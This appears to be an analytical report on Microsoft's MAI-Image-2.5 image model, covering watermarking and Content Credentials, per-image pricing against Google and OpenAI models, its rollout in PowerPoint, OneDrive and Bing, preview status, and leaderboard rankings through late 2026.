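Other AI products have done badly on this kind of test. When NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate thirty false claims, the model produced images for all thirty on the first attempt. Notebookcheck reports that the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots to make fake news posts that looked like they came from real broadcasters. Microsoft's Copilot complied but added a visible AI label, while Meta AI refused. Copilot can use several image models, so the result doesn't show how MAI-Image-2.5 would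 respond.

### Watermarks and Content Credentials

AI companies mainly use watermarks and Content Credentials to mark generated pictures. A watermark is part of the image itself, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern in the pixels that software can detect. Content Credentials are signed information attached to the file, recording how the picture was made or changed. They follow an open standard called C2PA, which Microsoft helped create.

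The marks on a picture from MAI-Image-2.5 depend on where the user makes it. In Microsoft 365, which includes PowerPoint, Microsoft always adds information about the use of AI to the file, but a visible watermark is optional. The visible watermark is also optional in Bing Image Creator, which offers Flash, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*. Microsoft introduced Content Credentials for all Bing Image Creator pictures in 2023, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images*. This was well before Microsoft had an image model of its own.

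Microsoft doesn't clearly promise that images developers make with MAI-Image-2.5 through Foundry will carry a watermark or Content Credentials. It says that all images from OpenAI's models on Azure include Content Credentials, but MAI-Image-2.5 isn't one of those models, and its model card doesn't mention watermarks or credentials. Microsoft asks developers to disclose that their images are AI-generated.

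It is unclear from Suleyman's keynote whether MAI-Image-2.5's images are watermarked. In Microsoft's transcript he says that "all outputs are watermarked", but this comes in the second half of a sentence about voice models. He may have meant the outputs of all seven models, or only the speech.

Microsoft can put a hidden mark in pictures. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* describes a developer's analysis of Paint, which found a hidden identifier in AI-generated images. Adding it changed 193,376 of the 262,144 pixels in a test picture, but too slightly to see. The same identifier appeared in the Content Credentials. Office Watch suspected that other Microsoft services do the same and that the company could trace pictures to individual accounts, but the analysis covered only Paint and Photos and didn't establish either.

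Google says that every image from its Nano Banana models includes SynthID, its invisible watermark. Microsoft doesn't give a similar assurance for Foundry, which matters to buyers who need every picture marked at the source. OpenAI supports both SynthID and C2PA, and anyone can upload a file to its checking tool to look for either.

SynthID, an invisible watermark, helps only if somebody checks for it, and NewsGuard found that ordinary viewers may not have a tool to detect it. NewsGuard also found that people could easily crop out Google's visible logo. Content Credentials are easier to lose than SynthID because a screenshot creates a new file without them.

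Microsoft's own researchers recommend combining the two methods, according to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026). They also warn that someone could try to discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial AI edit and attaching accurate credentials that disclose it. Viewers might then dismiss the whole picture as fake.

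## What an image costs on each side

At launch, MAI-Image-2.5 generated a 1024 × 1024 image for about 4.8 cents, about 28% less than the 6.7 cents for Nano Banana 2. The saving was probably closer to 16% for edits, where Microsoft's model outranked Google's. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 cost 5.3 cents at medium quality, half a cent more than Microsoft's model, and had much higher Arena scores.

### From tokens to cents

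Developers pay for all these models by the token, the unit the companies use to bill for text and pictures. There are separate rates for the prompt, any picture the customer supplies and the picture the model returns. The table shows these rates in dollars per million tokens. The first two rows come from Microsoft's launch post and the third from Google's price list. The last also comes from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's model through Foundry.

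| Model | Text input | Image input | Image output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $47.00 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | $1.75 | $1.75 | $19.50 |
| Nano Banana 2 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $60.00 |
| GPT-Image-2 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $30.00 |

A buyer can't rank the models from this table, because they use different numbers of tokens for the same picture. According to fal's *microsoft/mai-image-2.5*, the sales page of a company that hosts the model, each picture from MAI-Image-2.5 counts as 1,024 output tokens. Nano Banana 2 uses 1,120 at the same size, according to apiyis.pages.dev, a guide for developers. The output therefore costs:

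```
MAI-Image-2.5:  1,024 × $47.00 / 1,000,000 = $0.0481
Flash:          1,024 × $19.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0200
Nano Banana 2:  1,120 × $60.00 / 1,000,000 = $0.0672
```

Google's own price list gives the same 6.7 cents, and token-plan.pages.dev, which tracks AI prices, still showed it in June. Maxim AI's *MAI-Image-2.5-Flash Cost Calculator* also gives 2.0 cents for Flash. A fifty-token prompt adds only 0.025 cents to the price of an MAI-Image-2.5 image.

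OpenAI has the lowest output rate in the table, but its model uses more tokens at higher quality settings. In May, a 1024 × 1024 image from GPT-Image-2 cost 0.6 cents at low quality, 5.3 at medium and 21.1 at high, according to YingTu's *GPT Image 2 API Price* (2026). At $30 per million tokens, those prices imply about 200, 1,770 and 7,030 tokens. OpenAI was therefore far cheaper than Microsoft at low quality but more than four times as expensive at high quality.

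Microsoft had also raised the price of its flagship image model. In April it charged $19.50 per million output tokens for MAI-Image-2-Efficient, which it said was nearly 41% less than MAI-Image-2. That implies a price of about $33 for MAI-Image-2, so MAI-Image-2.5, at $47, cost about 42% more. Flash kept the $19.50 rate and added editing.

### The price of an edit

An edit costs more than a new picture because the customer also pays for the picture that goes in. Microsoft doesn't give the number of tokens in a source picture in its documentation. If a 1024 × 1024 source counts as 1,024 tokens, like the output, and the instruction takes 50, an edit with MAI-Image-2.5 costs:

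```
instruction:        50 ×  $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.0003
source picture:  1,024 ×  $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.0082
edited picture:  1,024 × $47 / 1,000,000 = $0.0481
total                                    = $0.0566
```

The same assumption gives 2.2 cents for Flash, 6.8 for Nano Banana 2 and about 6.1 for GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. Google charges a sixteenth of Microsoft's rate for input images, so its price barely changes and Microsoft's saving shrinks from 28% to about 16%.

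The saving disappears if source pictures use many more tokens than this. If a picture uses the same number of tokens in both models, MAI-Image-2.5 becomes the more expensive one at about 2,500 tokens. A large photograph might exceed that if Microsoft counts tokens in proportion to pixels. Customers can avoid the extra charge by shrinking the photograph first, which loses little detail in the result because MAI-Image-2.5 can't return more than about one megapixel.

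There is some evidence that customers do send the model pictures. OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, a listing stored in November, gives an average price of $7.60 per million input tokens. Text costs $5 and pictures cost $8, so pictures must have made up about 87% of input tokens, assuming nobody got a discount. Many requests must therefore have been edits, though not necessarily 87% of them, because a source picture contains far more tokens than a typical prompt.

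### "Market-leading quality per dollar"

In the footnote to this claim, Microsoft compared Arena scores for both generation and editing with the May list price of new 1024 × 1024 images only. The comparison therefore included Microsoft's editing score but left out the price of the source image, for which Google charges much less.

Microsoft doesn't specify in the footnote which of OpenAI's quality settings it used. Medium is the obvious choice. Joe (2026) tested all three settings in *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* and judged that medium best balanced quality and speed.

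The simplest calculation divides each model's Arena score by the cost of 1,000 pictures. But Arena scores have no natural zero, so subtracting 1,000 points from all of them leaves the Arena ranking unchanged but can change which model has the best ratio. The table uses the generation scores of 3 June and assumes that GPT-Image-2 earned its score at the medium setting.

| Model | Score | Cost of 1,000 pictures | Points per dollar | Points per dollar after subtracting 1,000 |
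|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 1254 | $48 | 26.1 | 5.3 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1269 | $67 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-Image-2, medium | 1384 | $53 | 26.1 | 7.2 |

Microsoft and OpenAI tie in the first calculation, and OpenAI wins the second comfortably. For editing, Microsoft beats OpenAI by 29.2 to 27.7 with the ordinary scores and loses by 8.4 to 8.8 after the subtraction. Google comes last every time. (If OpenAI's score came from the high setting, 1,000 pictures would cost $211 and Microsoft would win easily.)

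The more useful test for a buyer is whether any competitor offered equal or better quality for less, and on the footnote's terms MAI-Image-2.5 mostly passes. Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2 at medium both cost more. GPT-Image-1.5 cost 3.4 cents at medium, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 1.5*, but Microsoft's model had overtaken it on Arena. The possible exception is GPT-Image-2's low setting, which at 0.6 cents a picture would be hard to beat if voters liked the results even moderately well.

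A model can pass this test without being the best value. For another half a cent, a customer could get a picture that voters would be expected to prefer 68 times in 100, and few businesses that care about quality would turn that down. Microsoft's "market-leading" claim holds up well against Nano Banana 2 at Google's standard price, but it also has to hold up against OpenAI.

Nano Banana Pro doesn't improve Google's position in this comparison, because it scored no higher than Nano Banana 2 on either leaderboard, and Google sells Nano Banana 2 as the economical model.

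### When the answer changes

Comparing prices for a square 1024 × 1024 picture favors Microsoft. YingTu lists a medium-quality 1024 × 1536 picture from GPT-Image-2 at 4.1 cents, less than the smaller square one. MAI-Image-2.5 can't make a picture that large, and its biggest costs 4.8 cents. So for a poster or a wide web banner, OpenAI offers more pixels and a higher-ranked model for less money.

Google's prices also favour large pictures. Nano Banana 2 costs 4.5 cents at 0.5K (512 pixels), 6.7 at 1K, 10.1 at 2K and 15.1 at 4K. A 4K picture has sixteen times as many pixels as a 1K picture but costs only 2.25 times as much, because the model uses at most 2,520 tokens for it, as Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* confirms. The 4K picture costs about 0.9 cents per megapixel, compared with 4.6 for MAI-Image-2.5. Someone who needs pictures for print would pay Microsoft less per picture but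 have to enlarge them with other software.

Google also halves its price for batch jobs, in which developers submit many requests together and wait longer for the results. A 1K image from Nano Banana 2 then costs 3.4 cents, less than one from MAI-Image-2.5, which scored lower for generation. Microsoft announced no batch discount at launch, but it offered Flash for bulk work at 2.0 cents an image. The full model's second place in editing doesn't necessarily apply to Flash.

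Failed attempts can outweigh all of these differences:

```
cost per usable picture = price per attempt / share of attempts that work
```

MAI-Image-2.5 stays cheaper than Nano Banana 2 per successful edit only if it succeeds at least 84% as often. If Google's model gets 80 edits in 100 right, Microsoft's has to get about 67 right. Nobody has published success rates for both models on the same edits, and the rate probably varies a lot with the type of edit. When OpenRouter ran the same editing prompts on 62 models, MAI-Image-2.5 tied for first at removing a person along with their shadow and reflection, but tied for 33rd at removing one cup from a row of five. Each result comes from a single prompt, so it is only weak evidence of how often a customer would have to retry.

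Refusals could affect the cost as much, because Azure's filter blocked ten of the forty prompts in the largest independent test. Microsoft doesn't say in its launch post whether it charges for blocked requests. If it does, that rate would raise the cost of a generated picture from 4.8 cents to 6.4, almost the same as Google's; otherwise, the customer loses only time.

OpenRouter lists a median wait of 23 seconds for a picture. If a designer who earns $30 an hour watches the screen for that long, the wait costs almost 20 cents in wages, about four times the price of the picture. The 1.9-cent gap between Microsoft's and Google's prices equals about two seconds of the designer's pay. List prices therefore matter mainly to companies that make pictures by the thousand with nobody waiting, who are also best able to use Google's batch discount.

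### Prices since June

Google was the first of the two companies to add a model after the launch. Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026) reported on 1 July that the new model was faster and meant for high-volume work, the market Microsoft was targeting with Flash.

In July, Microsoft introduced a more expensive model, MAI-Image-2.5 Pro, which kept the standard model's input prices but charged $106 per million output tokens. If Pro also uses 1,024 tokens per picture, each one costs 10.9 cents, about 60% more than a Nano Banana 2 picture of the same size, so Microsoft's best pictures are no longer cheaper than Google's.

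In September, Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) claimed "the best price-per-Elo performance in the world" for the next model. It gives no prices or calculation, and a ratio of price to Elo has the same zero-point problem as the June claim. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists the same rates as GPT-Image-2 ($5, $8 and $30), but it has two quality settings above high, so its most expensive images may well cost more.

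The first clear price cut came on 17 November with MAI-Image-2.7. 杨 (2026) reports in the Chinese news site DoNews that Microsoft charges about $35 per thousand images for the main model and $10 for the Flash variant. The main model's price is 27% below the launch price of MAI-Image-2.5, and Flash is half its earlier launch price. Microsoft made price the theme of the whole event, which it titled *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

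Microsoft also said that MAI-Image-2.7 cost about a fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6. According to 杨, the comparison used that model's "max" setting, and Microsoft cautioned that the result depends on the configuration, task and evaluation method. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Image 2.7*, leaves out the setting and gives the figure only as 20% "of the price of GPT Image 2.6", crediting the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-Image-2 cost four times as much at high quality as at medium, so omitting the setting could make a modest saving look much larger.

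Microsoft's price advantage over Nano Banana 2 grew from 28% with MAI-Image-2.5 to about 48% with MAI-Image-2.7, measured against Google's June price of $67 per thousand images. Google's batch price of $34 still matches the price of the newer Microsoft model, and only Microsoft's Flash variant is well below it. Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, so the comparison is better evidence that Microsoft cut its own prices than that it undercuts Google's latest model.

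Customers who stayed with MAI-Image-2.5 didn't benefit from the cut. In November, OpenRouter still listed it at $8 for image input and $47 for output, so a generated picture cost 4.8 cents, the same as in June, when Microsoft's newer and better model cost 3.5 cents.

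## Where the model runs in Microsoft's products

By late July 2026, MAI-Image-2.5 was the default model in Bing Image Creator and for the main photo edits in OneDrive. In PowerPoint, business customers could choose it from a menu of several image models, two of them from OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't mention the Copilot chatbot in its posts about the rollout. In September, the company was still advising developers not to use the model for production work.

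| Place | At launch, 2 June | Later in 2026 | What people do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | Live | In production for edits by July | Make pictures and slides, change pictures |
| OneDrive | Rolling out | Default for "key" edits by July | Remove distractions, clean up backgrounds |
| Bing Image Creator | Not mentioned | Default by July | Make and edit pictures |
| Microsoft Foundry | Preview | Still a preview on 4 September | Build the model into their own software |
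| MAI Playground | Open | Open | Try the models |
| OpenRouter | Announced | Listed with prices in November | Reach the model through a shared service |

Foundry is a separate service for developers, and people don't need it to make slides in PowerPoint. Windows Central confused this at launch when it wrote that the image models were coming to PowerPoint and OneDrive for "Foundry (preview) users".

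### PowerPoint

In PowerPoint, people type a request to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and get back a picture or a whole slide. On launch day, Microsoft said MAI-Image-2.5 was already generating images there. In July, Microsoft AI said the model was in production for image-to-image work, so PowerPoint probably got generation first and editing later.

Microsoft's *PowerPoint* (2026), an entry in the company's public list of new features, lists the choice of image model as launched worldwide in May for the desktop program. According to the change history in cloudscout.one's *PowerPoint* (2026), the entry at first named only OpenAI's GPT Image, Flux and an automatic setting, and Microsoft added its own MAI-Image on 7 May. MAI-Image-2.5 came out almost four weeks later, so the first MAI option in PowerPoint was almost certainly an older model.

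Only some customers can choose. itelio's *(Updated) Flux.2 Flex model availability in PowerPoint for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft notice to administrators that describes the menu. It sits at the top of the Copilot pane and is set to "Auto". The text models come first, and users have to scroll past them and open a section called "Image models". They also need a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, which Microsoft sells to businesses. Home users on the Personal, Family and Premium plans get no choice of model, according to Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in PowerPoint?*

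Users who leave the menu on Auto may never learn which company's model made the picture. The notice explains how to select a model, but not whether PowerPoint identifies the one Auto selected. Office Watch generally found Auto good at matching models to requests, but after a later test it raised the concern that Microsoft would steer requests to its own cheaper models. There is no direct evidence that Microsoft does this, though it has a financial reason to and hasn't published how Auto assigns requests.

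It is also unclear which version of MAI-Image-2.5 is on PowerPoint's menu. Office Watch's *PowerPoint AI Image Models in Copilot* lists "MAI Image 2.5", while the later test lists "MAI Image 2.5 Flash". Microsoft may have replaced one with the other, or the first name may be short for the second. If PowerPoint uses Flash, its users aren't getting the model that came second on Arena.

### OneDrive

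OneDrive suits an image editor better, because people already store their photographs there. In June, Microsoft said the model was "rolling out", which usually means some accounts get a feature before others. By 23 July, it was the default for "key" editing tasks. Microsoft AI didn't list those tasks or say which countries and subscriptions had them.

Microsoft AI's published results include the rise in saved edits and the shorter waits described earlier, as well as "2.5x greater efficiency" at medium load. If that means edits per chip, each edit takes 60% less computing than before. But Microsoft AI didn't name the model it was comparing against, so the figures are evidence that the feature improved, but not that Microsoft had removed an OpenAI model.

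OneDrive already had some generative editing. Windows Central's *OneDrive has a new generative AI photo tool* describes AI Restyle, which turns a photo into an anime scene or a film poster with one tap, on phones and on the web. A style button like this hides the choice of model, which suits people who only want the picture and lets Microsoft change models without users having to do anything.

### Bing Image Creator and Copilot

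Bing Image Creator's switch between models is the best documented. It opened in March 2023 and later used OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Microsoft then added OpenAI's GPT-4o at no charge, according to its post *Bing Image Creator adds GPT-4o alongside DALL-E3*. MAI-Image-1 joined them in November 2025, but users had to select it from the menu, and it wasn't available in the EU at first, according to Neowin's *Microsoft rolls out MAI-Image-1 AI image generator model on Bing*.

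Eight months later, on 23 July 2026, Microsoft AI announced that Bing Image Creator was now "100% in-house by default", with MAI-Image-2.5 handling both generation and editing. Users may still be able to choose OpenAI's models, since the statement covers only the default. But most people rarely change a default, so this was a much bigger step than adding MAI-Image-1 as an option.

Copilot is harder to follow because Microsoft uses the name for a consumer chatbot, a chatbot for work and the assistant inside Office programs. Microsoft first used its own image models in a small part of Copilot called Copilot Audio Expressions, which reads text aloud. MAI-Image-1 began illustrating stories there in November 2025. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported that MAI-Image-2 started rolling out across Copilot and Bing Image Creator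 on 19 March 2026, and that a year earlier the two products had made their images "almost entirely" with OpenAI's models.

At the same time, Microsoft was adding OpenAI's new GPT-Image-1.5 to the work version of Copilot. It planned to finish the rollout to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat by the end of March, according to the notice in itelio's *(Updated) OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 model is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft may have been giving consumers its own model and office workers OpenAI's, though it didn't describe it that way.

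OpenAI's next model, GPT-Image-2, followed within weeks. Office Watch's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* found it in PowerPoint and "coming soon" to Copilot Chat. On 5 May, CIAOPS's *Revisiting Copilot image generation analysis* (2026) reported that Copilot had it. The blogger ran the same prompt twice, the second time adding a request to use "the new openAI image 2 model". Naming a model in a prompt is less reliable than choosing it from a menu, because Copilot could ignore the request without the user knowing.

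Neither the June launch post nor the July post says that MAI-Image-2.5 runs in Copilot's chat. Microsoft was eager to list the products that had switched to the model, so the omission suggests that chat had not switched by July.

Microsoft's July list also includes Dynamics 365, its software for sales and customer service, because the Dynamics 365 call centre product uses the speech model MAI-Voice-2-Flash, not the image model. Azure is on the list for the same reason.

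### How far Microsoft replaced OpenAI's models

The day after the July post, Bloomberg's *Microsoft is replacing OpenAI image models in PowerPoint, Bing* (2026) quoted Suleyman on the in-house technology: "It's faster, it's cheaper, it's higher quality, it drives better retention". The headline is more accurate for Bing than for PowerPoint.

| Product | Earlier image models | MAI-Image-2.5's role by July | What remained of OpenAI's |
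|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator | DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, later joined by Microsoft's own | Default | Possibly some menu options |
| PowerPoint | GPT Image and Flux | In production for edits | GPT-Image-2 and GPT-Image-1.5 |
| OneDrive | Not disclosed | Default for key edits | Not disclosed |
| Copilot chat | GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, with MAI-Image-2 in some versions | None announced | Probably most work images |

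When Office Watch tested PowerPoint after the July announcement, the menu still offered both OpenAI models. Office Watch recommended GPT-Image-2 for slides with a lot of text and GPT-Image-1.5 for quick edits. It suggested Microsoft's model for "the simple stuff", though it couldn't get that model to produce an image. Microsoft could still be sending most automatic requests to its own model, which would have sharply reduced OpenAI's share of PowerPoint images without changing the menu, but only Microsoft has the data to show whether it is.

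The cost claim is more credible than the quality claim. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the in-house models were about 85% cheaper to run in PowerPoint, close to the "up to 84%" in the July post. Microsoft pays no licence fee for OpenAI's models for now, because of the companies' long partnership, but it has to supply the computers that run them, and a lighter model needs fewer. Customers see little of that saving. A developer who chose MAI-Image-2.5 over GPT-Image-2 at medium quality saved about half a cent on a five-cent picture. The PowerPoint figure may not be comparable, though, because Microsoft didn't say which GPT-Image-2 quality setting it used there.

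Microsoft hasn't published evidence of higher quality or better retention in PowerPoint. The closest evidence is the rise in saved edits in OneDrive, a different product, where the comparison was with an unnamed predecessor. On Arena, GPT-Image-2 was well ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 at both generation and editing. Suleyman could still be right about PowerPoint, where people may care more about getting a plain illustration quickly than about getting the best possible picture, but outsiders can't check.

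Suleyman also said that MAI models were in more than half of Microsoft's products and were being tested in all of them. Those figures cover the whole MAI family, including the text and speech models, so they don't show how widely Microsoft uses MAI-Image-2.5.

### What "preview" means for a developer

To use the model through Foundry, developers needed a paid Azure subscription, permission to deploy models and a project in a supported region. The model was available there as a public preview, despite the "production-ready" wording of the launch post.

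In a 2025 version of its model lifecycle policy, Microsoft defined preview models as experimental. It can change a preview model's weights (its trained parameters), the software that runs it and the format of requests, and it doesn't promise that the model will ever become a finished product. Once a model is "generally available", Microsoft fixes the weights and the request format and considers the model suitable for production.

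Suppose a furniture shop builds a tool that puts its sofas into customers' rooms, and the tool works well on a few hundred test photographs. If it uses a preview model, Microsoft could change the weights the next month, and the fabric's color might start coming out slightly too warm. If the service went down during a sale, the shop would have no service-level agreement to rely on. In such a contract, a cloud company commits to keeping a service running and usually offers compensation when it fails.

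The two labels don't strictly contradict each other, since "production-ready" could describe the pictures and "preview" the service. But a developer who read only the launch post would reasonably have expected both to be ready for production. The mismatch became more awkward in July, when Microsoft AI wrote that the models it had shown at Build were "running in production, at scale" in Microsoft's own products. Microsoft can risk relying on a preview service more easily than a customer can, because it controls when the model changes and PowerPoint has three other image models to fall back on.

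In June, Microsoft's cloud offered business customers firmer terms for OpenAI's rival image model, GPT-Image-2, than for Microsoft's own. *Introducing OpenAI's GPT-image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced that Microsoft was selling the model through Foundry from 21 April, the day it came out. By June, Microsoft listed it as generally available, with a retirement date of 21 April 2027.

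Microsoft (2026) made the next models, MAI-Image-2.6 and its Flash variant, generally available on 27 October.

### The reported retirement

*MAI-Image-2.5 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a page on the third-party AI model tracker LLMReference, reports that Microsoft retired the model from Foundry on 1 October 2026. Microsoft's own pages don't confirm this, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The page inconsistently labels the model both "Deprecated" and "Retired", which are separate stages in Microsoft's policy. Existing customers can still use a deprecated model, but nobody can use a retired one. The page also gives instructions for using the model and says that Foundry "offers" it. It cites no announcement from Microsoft.

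The timing would also be odd. Under the 2025 policy, Microsoft labels a model "legacy" for at least 30 days and "deprecated" for at least another 90 before retiring it. Working back from 1 October gives these deadlines:

```
retired:                  1 October 2026
deprecated no later than: 3 July 2026
legacy no later than:     3 June 2026
```

Microsoft would have had to start winding the model down the day after it launched. A newer version of the policy makes the legacy stage optional, but the deadline for deprecation would still be 3 July if the 90-day rule hadn't changed. Yet on 4 September Microsoft listed MAI-Image-2.5 as a preview, and the sample command in its instructions still deployed it. Microsoft's catalogue also listed it as a preview in late September, with no retirement date.

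This doesn't completely rule out a retirement. Microsoft may give less notice for previews, and its June retirement schedule doesn't list any MAI image models, so it doesn't show whether this one was retired. The best evidence from after 1 October is OpenRouter's listing, which still included the model and its prices in November. OpenRouter sends requests to Azure, so the model was probably still running there, unless the listing was out of date.

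Anyone with a working deployment could check in seconds whether the model has been retired, because Microsoft says a retired model returns the error "410 Gone" for every request. Even if the report of its retirement is right, it applies only to developers who use Foundry. Microsoft could keep running the model in OneDrive or Bing after it stopped selling access to developers.

### How Google distributes Nano Banana

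Google has had a simpler job because it didn't have to replace another company's image models. It put Nano Banana in the Gemini app, its general AI assistant, where Nano Banana 2 became the default in February. Gemini users are likely to know the model's name, while someone touching up a photo in OneDrive has little reason to have heard of MAI-Image-2.5.

Google also has a separate program, Google Pics, where people make and edit images by describing what they want in ordinary language. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported that Google began moving it to a newer Nano Banana model on 16 November and expected to reach every eligible user within three days. Google gave a timetable and listed the eligible subscriptions, but Microsoft's posts about OneDrive included neither of these details.

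Google Pics, however, requires a subscription. Individuals need one of Google's paid AI plans (Plus, Pro or Ultra). Businesses need either the AI Expanded Access add-on or a Standard or Plus edition of the Business or Enterprise plans for Workspace, Google's rival to Microsoft 365. Schools need Google AI Pro for Education. Both companies put their office image tools behind subscriptions but offer free image generation for casual use, Google through the Gemini app and Microsoft through Bing Image Creator.

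The available usage figures, such as the 5 billion pictures mentioned earlier, favour Google, but they are old and cover only the first Nano Banana. Microsoft hasn't published a count for MAI-Image-2.5. In July it said its in-house models served "millions of users", but that figure included the speech models.

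## Whether Microsoft's position against Google lasted through 2026

Into the autumn, Microsoft's June model, MAI-Image-2.5, stayed slightly ahead of Nano Banana 2 at editing and behind it at generation, while newer models pushed both down the rankings. By September, Microsoft's newer MAI-Image-2.6 had passed Google's ranked models at both tasks, and in November MAI-Image-2.7 took first place for editing on one of the two main leaderboards. It is less clear how MAI-Image-2.7 compares with Nano Banana 2.1, which Google released in October.

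### A second set of rankings

Like Arena, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks image models by blind votes, but it uses different voters and prompts. It has an *Image Editing Leaderboard* and a *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

Artificial Analysis supplies the prompts itself rather than having visitors write them. According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, an early account of the site, it picked two models at random, gave both the same prompt and asked the public which picture matched the prompt better. For editing, both models get the same source picture and instruction. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* treats image generation and editing as separate benchmarks, as Arena does.

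On 21 June 2026, Artificial Analysis still based its text-to-image ranking on votes from users of its site. By 29 September it relied on a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and counted only public votes cast before 2026. A recruited panel is harder for a model's fans to influence, but its members are judging somebody else's picture, so they may overlook a slightly altered face.

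Arena has far more votes than Artificial Analysis. Arena reports that its editing leaderboard of 12 May drew on 26.5 million votes, with between 163,000 and 518,000 for each of Google's three best models. In September, Artificial Analysis had about 15,000 editing comparisons for Nano Banana 2 and about 13,000 for MAI-Image-2.5, so each score had a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 8 points, about twice the margin Arena gives for Google's models.

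Artificial Analysis appears to fix one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000 and score the others relative to it, so its scores can't be compared with Arena's. Its own scores from before and after the summer aren't comparable either. GPT-Image-2's generation score fell from 1339 in June to 1171 in September, and Nano Banana 2's fell from 1255 to 1124, probably because the firm had changed the voters.

### Where MAI-Image-2.5 stood

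Artificial Analysis's rankings don't show whether Microsoft or Google was ahead on launch day. On 8 May, before MAI-Image-2.5 came out, the firm ranked Nano Banana Pro second and Nano Banana 2 third for editing, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. On 21 June, MAI-Image-2.5 was neither in the top five for generation nor among the models added in the previous month, so the firm had probably not ranked it yet.

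The table shows how Microsoft's and Google's models stood on 29 September.

| Model | Released | Editing rank and score | Generation rank and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.6 | August 2026 | 3rd, 1135 | 5th, 1148 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 Flash | September 2026 | 4th, 1125 | 8th, 1105 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | June 2026 | 7th, 1113 | 10th, 1103 |
| Nano Banana 2 | February 2026 | 8th, 1108 | 6th, 1124 |
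| MAI-Image-2.5 Pro | July 2026 | 9th, 1107 | 12th, 1099 |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 13th, 1099 | 11th, 1100 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | June 2026 | 14th, 1089 | 19th, 1033 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | June 2026 | 25th, 1043 | 13th, 1094 |

MAI-Image-2.5 led Nano Banana 2 by 5 points at editing, or about 51 expected wins in 100, and trailed it by 21 at generation, or about 47. Each model's score has a margin of error of 8 points, so the uncertainty on each gap is about 11. Microsoft's editing lead could therefore easily be zero, while Google's generation lead is probably real. Arena's voters produced the same split in June, with a somewhat firmer editing lead for Microsoft that lasted into November. The two groups of voters were chosen differently but put the models in the same order at both tasks, which is better evidence than either result alone.

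The gap is much wider with the first Nano Banana, which scored 986 for editing in September, 127 points below MAI-Image-2.5. At that difference, Microsoft's model should win about 68 votes in 100. A headline that says Microsoft beat "Nano Banana" is clearly correct if it refers to this first version.

Flash is the weak point, trailing Nano Banana 2 on Artificial Analysis by 19 points at editing and 91 at generating images from text. With a 91-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer Google's image 63% of the time.

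MAI-Image-2.5 ranked second for image editing on Arena in June and seventh on Artificial Analysis in September, though the two sites' rankings aren't directly comparable. None of the six models above it in September was Google's. Two were versions of GPT-Image-2.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, two were newer Microsoft models, and one was Meta's newer Muse Image. The sixth, GPT-Image-2, had been ahead all along. By mid-November, MAI-Image-2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 also ranked above MAI-Image-2.5, so it is now probably ninth or lower.

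### What Microsoft released next

Microsoft released three more main models in the 24 weeks after Build, not counting new Flash variants. The ranks below are as of the dates shown.

| Model | Announced | Editing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 Pro | 23 July | 9th on Artificial Analysis (29 September) | 12th on Artificial Analysis (29 September) |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | 10 August | 2nd on Arena, 1st on Artificial Analysis (4 September) | 2nd on both (4 September) |
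| MAI-Image-2.7 preview | 27 October | 2nd on Artificial Analysis (October) | Not available |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | 17 November | 1st on Artificial Analysis (16 November) | – |

Voters rated Pro about the same as the standard model, at more than twice the price. In September it scored 6 points lower at editing and 4 lower at generation, both well within the margins of error. Microsoft AI had introduced Pro with praise from Rob Reilly, the chief creative officer of the advertising group WPP, who called its accurate lettering "a real breakthrough". Pro may still be better at small print, which a voter comparing whole pictures could miss, so this is worth testing before paying for it.

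MAI-Image-2.6 improved on MAI-Image-2.5 mostly at generation. On 10 August Microsoft AI reported a gain of 79 points on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 61 of 100 comparisons with the earlier model, and a gain of 91 points for text rendering. The gain at editing was only 19 points, to 1420, according to traeai's *See the full Image Edit leaderboard*, an automatic summary of a post by Arena. At least one number in the summary is suspicious, since it gives GPT-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.6 the same generation score but ranks them first and second. The editing figure is still plausible, because it implies an earlier score of 1401, which MAI-Image-2.5 had around its launch. The summary also ranks MAI-Image-2.5 fifth, which would mean that it fell three places on Arena in less than three months.

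Artificial Analysis also found that the model improved more at generation (45 points) than at editing (22 points). Microsoft had been behind Google in generation in June, so this release changed the comparison most.

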